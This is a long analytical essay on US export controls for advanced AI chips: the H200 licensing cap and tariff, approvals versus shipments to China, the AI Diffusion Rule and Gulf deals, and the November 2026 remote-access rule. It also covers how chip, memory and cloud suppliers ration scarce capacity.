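American buyers are moving to newer chips, though. If they buy only 100,000 H200s the next year, the Chinese limit will rise by just 50,000, and it will stop rising once they stop buying H200s. The limit never falls, because the count is cumulative, so China could receive its whole 500,000 in a year when no American company bought any H200s.

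Because US customers also have newer chips, a limit of half the American H200s is much stricter than a limit of half of American computing power. If US customers have a million H200s and a million B200s, they have about 51.8 billion TPP. The 500,000 H200s allowed to China would provide 7.9 billion, or 15% of that. The limit gets relatively stricter as Americans upgrade.

The cap also discourages designing chips specially for China. A chip with half the B200's specifications would have a TPP of 18,000 and pass both technical limits. But if Nvidia has sold none in the United States, it could export none to China, and BIS's summary of the rule covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when it was published. Forkast described a cut-down Blackwell chip called the B30A as still under government review. For the H200, every two extra chips sold in the United States allow one more to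 be sold in China, so Nvidia could raise its own limit by offering American customers a discount.

### The tariff as a price on top of permission

The day before the licensing rule took effect, Trump signed a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026) names the H200 and MI325X among them. Imports for use in US data centres are exempt, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional tariff imposed on imports of some semiconductors*.

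The United States charges for AI chip exports to China through a 25% import tariff, which works because the chips must pass through the country for testing. Chips for American data centres are exempt. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export goods, but the proclamation rules that out here, as EY (2026) explains. The government may have chosen an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

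The tariff and the licence are separate requirements, but the tariff, like any price rise, leaves the buyer less willing to accept other conditions. Suppose an H200 is valued at $20,000 on import and a Chinese company, given its local alternatives, would pay up to $27,000 for it. If Nvidia passes on the $5,000 duty in full, the company's gain drops from $7,000 to $2,000. If the KYC checks, customer lists and limits on sharing models cost the company more than $2,000 per chip, Nvidia has to absorb part of the duty or lose the sale.

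The tariff gives the US government a financial interest in approving sales, and it does not limit how many chips China gets if buyers are willing to pay. If the declared import value equalled the sale price, $2.4 billion of sales would raise $600 million.

### Approved, shipped and installed

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's licensing records for AI chips bound for China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved 879,868, or 26%, between December 2025 and May 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took the ratio as a sign that officials weren't approving everything. But applicants who expect cuts have a reason to ask for too much, which weakens that evidence. The 50% cap would also have forced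 some refusals unless US customers had received at least 6.8 million chips of the same models.

Approval to export chips does not mean that they have shipped. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) quoted a Commerce Department official making this point on 24 February. In mid-May, about ten Chinese firms had licences but none had received a chip (TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026)). The committee's records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of 11 May. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) specifies that he was counting Hong Kong as well as the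 mainland.

Public debate has sometimes confused approvals with shipments. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the former US official Chris McGuire called it astonishing that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The records show approvals for 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, which total 272,000, or 31% of all chips *approved*. McGuire's complaint about the review still stands, because it concerns what BIS was willing to allow. However, the Pentagon added some of the recipients to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, and the January rule excludes military users as defined in the export regulations rather than companies on that list.

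The first sizeable deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cited the *Financial Times*. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong.

In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed Hopper-generation data-centre products, which include the H200 (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). At a guess of $25,000 per chip, that would be 96,000 chips, about 11% of the number approved by May. That would be far fewer than the Hong Kong stockpile, so Nvidia had probably not yet booked most of the stockpiled chips as sales.

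Nobody has published a count of installed chips. It could be well below the number shipped, because some chips may be in warehouses and, Tom's Hardware reported, Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the ones Beijing wanted kept there.

### China's permission and Nvidia's refusal

Chinese companies wanted the H200, and by the end of October a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. But the Chinese government was holding up deliveries. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, must approve every purchase and decides case by case, because the government worries about relying on the chips. The US government also reviews sales case by case, out of concern about what China could do with them.

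In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of the chips for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted the companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models. Regulators also wanted most of each company's US-licensed allowance to be kept outside mainland China. The *Financial Times* put that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, though BIS's records show 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

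On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Possible reasons include the resignation a week earlier of chief executive Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales for months, BIS's recent tightening of its rules on third countries, and the hundreds of thousands of chips already waiting for Beijing's approval. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). Nvidia had not announced a resumption by early December. On 3 December, Libnanews' *Nvidia et la Chine* (2026) was still citing the approvals up to May.

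A sale of Nvidia's AI chips to China needs the agreement of the US government, Nvidia, the customer and the Chinese government, and any of them can change its mind later. The US government can block a sale by refusing a licence, but granting one doesn't make Nvidia sell, the customer buy or the Chinese government allow the import. Licensing is therefore much better at denying China chips than at getting Chinese companies to use them, which limits its value if the US government wants those companies to depend on American hardware.

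The customer and its government may also value access differently. Under the concession formula in the previous section, a Chinese cloud company might accept harsh terms for H200s because its alternatives are worse. A government that wants a domestic chip industry may see the same imports as harmful to that goal. Washington can then offer access that Chinese companies badly want and still get very little for it from Beijing.

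### Dependence or capability

The US government defends the sales partly by arguing that the chips are generations behind the latest technology (Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026)). Kessler also said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia pointed to American jobs and manufacturing in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

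One argument for allowing sales is that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Companies that train models on Nvidia chips write their code for Nvidia's software and hire engineers who know it, so switching becomes expensive and they buy Nvidia again. Their money funds Nvidia's research instead of a Chinese competitor's, and the United States could later threaten to withhold the chips. On this argument, a total ban gives every Chinese AI company a reason to help a local chipmaker succeed.

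Opponents reply that the H200 would be useful to China immediately. It is good for training models, where Chinese alternatives fall short, and a government can't take it back after delivery. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, had already called Chinese use of the weaker H20 a "strategic threat". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the administration had turned export controls into a bargaining tool in its negotiations with Beijing.

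By TPP, 10,000 H200s are equivalent to about 4,400 B200s. If all 879,868 approved chips were H200s, they would be equivalent to about 387,000 B200s. TPP is a peak figure, and real performance also depends on memory, networking and software. Each chip is "generations behind", but that is not very reassuring about the total, because a company with enough electricity can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Rasgon thought the approvals were "not that many" and called the H200 shipments a rounding error next to the whole market. That may be right about Nvidia's revenue, but it is little help in judging what a particular Chinese developer could train.

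Both sides' arguments depend on the H200 being clearly better than what Chinese companies can get otherwise, because if it isn't, buying it creates no dependence and transfers no capability. The tripled server price suggests that it is better, at least for now. The two sides disagree about whether buyers would slow their own chip development in return, and the evidence from 2026 favours the opponents. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that the chips had arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic ones had taken over the market.

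Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If these cards keep customers using Nvidia's software, there is less reason to license the H200.

Beijing planned to let in limited numbers of H200s for training, where it lacked a good substitute, and to save as much inference work as it could for Chinese chips. It seems to have wanted the capability H200s provide without becoming dependent on them.

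## Chip quotas, government deals and data centres in third countries

Most countries, including Malaysia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), are neither close American allies nor under a US arms embargo. The US government wants these countries to build on American technology, but worries that someone will send American chips on to China, or that a Chinese company will rent them where they are.

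The Biden administration set a chip quota for each country. The Trump administration dropped the quotas and negotiated with individual governments, mainly in the Gulf. In 2026 it also tightened the rules on Chinese companies that buy or rent chips outside China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule extended licensing of advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, which could buy nearly freely. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under arms embargoes, including China, which still faced a presumption of denial. The middle tier was everyone else, including India, Israel, Singapore, the Gulf states and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

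Each middle-tier country got a quota of 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip at the time, has the same TPP as the H200, so the quota came to

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

A country's three-year quota was about half the roughly 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI had in one Memphis data centre in 2024. A government could double its quota by signing a security agreement with the United States.

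Small orders didn't count towards the quota, and operators of large data centres that met security standards could apply for an authorisation to buy chips outside it. A company from the top tier could get a universal authorisation and then build in middle-tier countries without a licence for each shipment. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company from the middle tier could get a national authorisation, which had its own ceiling for each country.

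| Limit under the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | In H100s or H200s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 | 747 |
| Country quota, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| National authorisation, per company and country, by end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 141,000 |

The percentages favoured companies that were already big. A cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than the country's whole quota of 49,900. A Malaysian start-up without an authorisation would have had to share that quota with every other buyer in the country without one.

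Nvidia called the rule misguided. Microsoft asked the new administration to remove the quantity limits for friendly countries, and warned that those countries would otherwise turn to China. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It cited the burden on companies and the diplomatic damage of treating dozens of countries as second-tier. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS promised a replacement but never fully described it.

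### Chips for investment in the Gulf

Two days after BIS dropped the quotas, President Trump announced in Abu Dhabi a five-gigawatt AI campus that the Emirati company G42 would build. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating there would get the rest. If each chip had the TPP of a B200, a full year's allowance would total 18 billion TPP, almost 23 times the old three-year quota.

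The United States asked for investment, tighter security and distance from China. The UAE had already pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than twice its annual economic output. Under the May agreement it would also finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. It promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to keep the chips from being diverted. By the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment.

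Saudi Arabia made a similar bargain. In November 2025 it raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, and its state-backed AI company, Humain, said it would not buy from Huawei.

The approvals were much smaller than the announcements. Exports to both countries still needed licences, and the first ones for the UAE went to American companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Even at the B200's lower performance, 35,000 chips come to 1.26 billion TPP. That is more than a country's quota under the Diffusion Rule, though G42 could have got more by applying for a national authorisation.

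Deliveries were smaller again. Microsoft reported that month that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE under earlier licences, and had permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992. If Microsoft used TPP to calculate these equivalents, it had the equivalent of about 6,800 H100s in place and permission to ship about 19,000 more.

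Approving chips in batches makes sense for the United States, because it can't take them back after delivery. As long as most of the chips are still to come, the Gulf governments have a reason to keep their promises.

It's harder to say what the promises are worth. Gulf sovereign funds were already large investors in the United States, and some of the $1.4 trillion would probably have gone there even without access to chips. Only the investment beyond that amount is a concession. Removing Huawei equipment is easier to check and closer to the purpose of export controls.

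### The American AI exports programme

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which is meant to help sell whole AI systems abroad. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The government picks some of these packages and supports them with diplomacy and finance, such as loans and guarantees. Commerce opened the programme in October 2025 by asking industry how it should work.

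The packages still have to comply with export controls, so a company the government backs may still need an export licence. The programme is mainly an inducement, since it gives foreign buyers a better offer without making their alternatives worse. Clayton and colleagues' argument about positive threats suggests that countries would have less reason to prepare for a cut-off than under a quota. That depends on buyers trusting the offer to last, but American chip policy has changed direction about once a year.

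### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries

A Chinese company could order chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS closed this route in November 2023 by requiring a licence for any buyer, wherever it is located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo.

The AI Diffusion Rule then moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its new worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed too. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. However, bona fide data centre operators could keep using and servicing the chips they already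 had "until further notice".

The guidance covered buying chips but not renting them. A Malaysian company with no Chinese owners could still buy thousands of Nvidia chips and rent them all to a Chinese AI developer. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

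### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS released an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 that restricts the renting of computing power by controlling chip exports. The rule took effect three days later, before the public comment period closed on 19 January 2027. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

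"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That allows

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757 H200s

or 333 B200s. Suppose a Malaysian operator has 2,000 H200s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese company. That is 9.5 million TPP, and the operator is under the limit. If the company rents 200 more, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence, although no chip has moved. Splitting the 800 between two sites doesn't help if they are linked, meaning that they share resources and balance workloads as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

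The November limit is low compared with the Diffusion Rule's quotas, which covered nearly all the large-scale computing in a country that lacked an authorisation. But it applies only to the computing that one data centre, or one linked group of them, provides to companies from the listed countries, so an operator with no such customers can install a million chips without reaching it.

The U.S. data-center chip rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the exemption covers access used exclusively for these systems, and that operators must file reports. The exemption probably matters a good deal to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The same chips can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on operators knowing what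 their customers run.

The rule now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This applies whoever the end customer is, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Department can add more countries. It also lists possible penalties for governments that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on imports from their countries.

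The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to licence requirements to have advanced chips made at foreign foundries. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Johnson (2026), in the news article *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported new restrictions on data centres in countries under arms embargoes, and 90 days for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales to get licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security rule differs on both points. It covers data centres "wherever located", including in allied countries, and the embargo list applies to where the customers have their headquarters. The 90 days are for data centres that already provided significant computing to customers headquartered in the listed countries before the rule came out. These data centres must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, "or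 face future export restrictions". Goods already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period.

Ninety days is short, given that Nvidia's H200 licences for China took more than half a year. Unless BIS works much faster this time, some operators will have to choose between dropping their Chinese customers in February and risking their future supply of chips.

The exemption for American companies seems to apply only to the five-country licence. An American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without that licence, but it needs a licence under the first part of the rule to rent 800 H200s to a Chinese company. The rule covers only exports and transfers abroad, so it apparently doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States.

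### Reactions to the November rule

Malaysia probably has the most to lose. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts data centre investment there at nearly $100 billion since 2021. Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa sees a risk to projects that rely on demand from Chinese AI companies.

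The Malaysian government chose to comply, at least at first. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should follow the new restrictions. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the position of data centres that serve third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)). The government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it had officially received the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

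Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating about two weeks later. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. This is nearly the opposite of the American position, since the five-country licence exempts American companies and applies to everyone else. Even if Anwar refuses to enforce the rule, he can't make Nvidia ship chips without a licence.

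Investors had become nervous before the rule came out. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported on 13 November that, according to banking executives, about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had halted. A smuggling investigation and the prospect of new controls had unsettled the sector. On 17 November, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company exposed to data centres, fell by as much as 19% during the day (*Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*, EconoTimes, 2026). If lenders keep holding back, projects with no Chinese customers may also suffer, because banks can't easily tell in advance which projects will get licences.

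China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures. House committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a message that America was serious about closing loopholes (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over chip sales abroad. The rule came out in the week Trump was due to visit China. In an unusual press release, BIS stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). BIS seems to have wanted people to know that the rule was not its own work. That may discourage companies hoping for quick licences,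 because BIS will handle their applications.

### Which design gives the United States more

As written, the Diffusion Rule was the most predictable of the three approaches, because a company could look up a country's quota and plan investments up to 2027. But the rule lasted four months, and companies that had planned around it wasted their time. Gulf buyers have a president's public backing but need a new licence for each batch of chips. The November rule sets a clear numerical limit, but anything above it is reviewed case by case. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier remote access contestable, so operators can't be sure how the law treats their past business.

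Negotiated deals let the United States demand the most from each country, because the value of access and the quality of the alternatives vary a lot between countries. The UAE has money, energy and large AI ambitions, so it could offer far more than a typical middle-tier country. A published quota offers everyone roughly the same terms, so the United States would forgo much of what a country like the UAE could offer. But deals only work well with a few countries that have a lot to give. It's hard to imagine the president negotiating a hundred of them, and each government will compare its terms with what the last one got.

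The November rule requires much less. An operator can keep its access by limiting its business with Chinese companies, and its government doesn't have to invest anything in return. An operator with few Chinese customers loses almost nothing by complying, but one that built its data centre for a single Chinese tenant could lose its whole business, and may well prefer to fill the building with Chinese chips.

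The Diffusion Rule would have left much of the administrative work to BIS, which would have had to keep a running total of chips exported to each of more than a hundred countries and vet operators seeking authorisations. The November rule shifts much of that work to exporters, foundries and data centres. They must investigate their customers, including for indirect Chinese ownership, and keep checking after the chips arrive. Government deals require less paperwork but more attention from senior officials, and someone still has to inspect the data centres.

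Microsoft's warning that countries would turn to China applied most strongly to the Diffusion Rule, because it limited countries with no particular connection to China, such as Poland and Portugal, which were in the middle tier. The November rule gives most countries little new reason to turn to China. The exceptions are the five that BIS singled out, where a local company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can import without one. Governments there may come to see the rule as protection for American cloud companies as much as a security measure.

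For now, a Malaysian operator that switched to Chinese chips would lose performance, because those chips still don't match the H200. Its own Chinese customers consider them second best for training. It might still switch for inference, where Beijing already wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors.

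## How suppliers ration chips, memory, cloud capacity and models

A Malaysian data centre operator with an American export licence still needs Nvidia to sell it chips this year rather than next, and Nvidia in turn depends on TSMC and the memory makers for timely supply. These companies rarely publish their rules for dividing scarce output. Outsiders learn about them mostly from earnings calls, leaks and customers' complaints, so the evidence is patchier than for export licences.

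### Why a supplier might not raise the price

A supplier with 100 units and orders for 150 could raise its price until customers want only 100. C.C. Wei says TSMC holds back on price partly to spare its customers, but there are also more self-interested reasons for restraint.

If TSMC raised its prices sharply during a shortage, a chip designer might start the five-year move to another foundry, and TSMC could eventually lose more than it had gained. The increase could also cause resentment. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) asked people about a hardware shop that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, and 82% called it unfair. Corporate buyers are probably harder to offend than shoppers, but they have much more money to spend on finding another supplier.

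A supplier may also doubt that its orders reflect real demand, because customers overstate their needs during a shortage. A price set to match those inflated orders would be too high. If the supplier allocates supply instead of raising the price, it can ask each customer what the order is for.

Selling to the highest bidders could also leave a supplier with one or two enormous customers, who could then threaten to buy elsewhere. A supplier that keeps several buyers in business can more easily refuse one buyer's demands, because it can sell to the others. A supplier that owns part of a buyer may also want that buyer to get more than the buyer would win by bidding.

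Antitrust law gives American firms little reason to hold prices down. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court said that charging monopoly prices is not in itself unlawful, although EU law forbids dominant firms from charging unfair prices. An American firm runs a greater risk if it uses scarce supply to exclude rivals, for example by giving priority to customers who buy nothing from a competitor. Fear of an antitrust case therefore mainly gives firms a reason to divide supply by a rule they could defend in court.

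### Dividing 100 units among three buyers

Suppose a supplier has 100 units at a list price of $20,000 each. A large buyer orders 80, a medium buyer 50 and a small buyer 20, and each needs every unit it orders. The supplier could divide the units in several ways.

| Rule | Large buyer (orders 80) | Medium buyer (orders 50) | Small buyer (orders 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 53.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
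| Strict priority, largest first | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Equal shares, up to the order | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Auction | 30 | 50 | 20 |

Under the pro rata rule, every buyer gets the same fraction of its order, here 100/150, or two-thirds. The auction result depends on how much each buyer values a unit. The table assumes $30,000 for the large buyer, $40,000 for the medium one and $50,000 for the small one. The price rises to $30,000, where the large buyer is indifferent between buying and going without, and it takes the 30 units the others leave. If the large buyer valued a unit at $60,000, it would get all 80 and the medium buyer would get none.

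The auction brings in $3 million and the other rules bring in $2 million. The supplier gives up $1 million by allocating at the list price, but every buyer that receives units then has something to lose by annoying it.

The pro rata rule has a serious flaw. Suppose the small buyer still needs 20 but orders 40. Total orders rise to 170, and it gets

40 × 100 / 170 ≈ 23.5

That is more than it needs, and the extra 10.2 units come from the two buyers who ordered only what they needed. An order of 32.5 would have given it exactly the 20 it needs. If the other two also double their orders, each buyer again gets two-thirds of what it needs, but the supplier now receives orders for 300 units instead of 150 and may build a factory to meet demand that doesn't exist.

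*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) identifies this shortage gaming as one of four reasons why orders vary more than sales as they pass up a supply chain. In a companion article, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang describe a 1980s memory chip shortage in which customers placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from whoever delivered first and cancelled the rest. One of their remedies is to allocate by past sales instead of current orders. This removes the reward for exaggerating orders, but it puts a new AI company at a disadvantage because it has no past purchases.

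Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, proved that a broad class of allocation rules encourages buyers to inflate their orders, while another class, which includes equal shares, leads them to order truthfully. Under equal shares, the small buyer in the example already gets its 20 units, and the large buyer would get 40 even if it ordered 500. However, no rule that makes buyers tell the truth also maximises their total profits. Equal shares gives the large and medium buyers 40 units each even if one of them would earn far more from the last ten. Cachon and Lariviere also found that a supplier may build more capacity under a rule that buyers can manipulate, which might help in a real shortage.

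### Making buyers commit

To discourage exaggerated orders, suppliers must make buyers take the whole order when supply turns up, or forfeit a deposit on the units they cancel. If buyers pay only for delivered units, the small buyer could order 32.5, receive 20 and have no surplus to pay for. Prepayment also shifts some of the cost of new capacity to customers, but it favours buyers with cash, who may not be the ones with the best use for the chips.

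A multi-year reservation goes further, since the supplier promises part of its future output. In *Meta Signs $10 Billion-Plus Cloud Deal With Google*, McLaughlin and Huang reported a six-year agreement for servers, storage and networking. Reservations shift the shortage to buyers without them. If demand is 120 units and supply is 100, an even division gives each buyer 83% of what it wants. But if half the supply is already promised, the other buyers want 70 units and only 50 remain, so they get 71%.

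A company can also lose capacity it has reserved if it rents from an AI developer whose own researchers later want it. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes developers that pay in advance for gigawatts of computing, rent out what they don't yet need and keep the option to take it back. It sees this at Meta and SpaceX.

Investment can tie suppliers and their customers more closely together. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, says Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap cloud computing in its early years and received billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of future revenue. By 2025 the relationship was no longer exclusive, though Microsoft still took 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that buys its chips.

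A supplier that owns a stake in a customer can gain more by selling to it than to an unrelated buyer at the same price. Suppose a $20,000 chip would earn a cloud company $30,000 more than it cost. If the chipmaker owns 10% of that company, the sale is worth about $23,000 to it, compared with $20,000 from an unrelated buyer. The chipmaker therefore has a reason to favour the company it partly owns, even when the other buyer needs the chip more.

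Clouds and model developers also use priority tiers and usage caps. OpenAI sells programmers the same model at four speeds, from Priority to Batch, and Anthropic offers Priority and Batch. Consumer subscriptions typically cap use over a period of hours or a month. In *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services*, Zhong (2026) asks why companies ration use this way instead of giving customers who pay less a worse model. Zhong models a monopolist that can produce information only at a limited rate and doesn't know how urgently each customer needs an answer. An answer at time τ is worth e^(−rτ) to a customer with urgency r, so its value falls faster for more impatient customers.

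Zhong proves that the provider earns most by selling everyone different amounts of the same service, the one that a customer with unlimited access would choose. Making the service worse for some customers would reduce revenue. Impatient customers buy a small allowance at a high unit price because a late answer is nearly useless to them, while patient customers buy a large allowance at a lower unit price.

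A usage cap doesn't prove that a company is short of chips, because a profitable company would impose one anyway. When customers can pay to move up the queue, the provider is rationing partly by price. Caps are better evidence of a shortage when they arrive suddenly or when no plan lets a customer buy more. Zhong also assumes that the provider sticks to its published menu, which AI companies don't always do.

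### Packaging and memory

TSMC's main advanced packaging method is CoWoS, which places the processor and memory side by side on a shared base. Morgan Stanley estimated in mid-2025 that Nvidia would take about 60% of worldwide CoWoS capacity in 2026, with Broadcom and AMD far behind. The estimate doesn't show whether TSMC favoured Nvidia or Nvidia ordered early and in bulk. Either way, less capacity is left for a start-up designing its own chip.

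TSMC checks how far data centres have got, which guards against phantom orders because a customer can inflate an order much more easily than it can put up a building. The checks also favour companies that already have land, power and money.

Memory makers, by contrast, both ration supply and raise prices steeply. In June 2026, the investment bank Jefferies predicted that memory prices would rise 40–50% in the third quarter and another 30–40% in the fourth, according to Nusca (2026), in *Google*. Together, those increases would take prices to 1.8–2.1 times their second-quarter level by year-end. Jefferies expected no relief until 2028, when new supply arrives.

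Even at such prices, many buyers can't get as much as they want. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already booked its 2026 production. Two months later, Micron told analysts that it had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 high-bandwidth memory. It expected to meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from several key customers. High-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, so each bit made for an AI chip displaces about three that could have gone into phones and laptops.

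In December 2025 Micron also announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand, a decision no consumer could have changed by offering to pay more. Micron said the move would improve supply for larger, strategic customers.

The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). The other half goes to buyers without that protection, and price largely determines who gets it. IDC expects phone makers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Even large buyers are not fully protected. Apple has raised the prices of its larger products, and Nusca reports that it is lobbying the US government for permission to buy Chinese memory.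 Washington's restrictions on Chinese suppliers therefore increase the leverage of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, which also dominate ordinary memory.

### Nvidia's allocation and the antitrust investigation

In September 2024 Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, told investors that he and Elon Musk had begged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for GPUs over dinner and asked him to take more of their money. Ellison meant the story to be funny, but it fits a market in which two of the richest people in the world couldn't get chips simply by paying.

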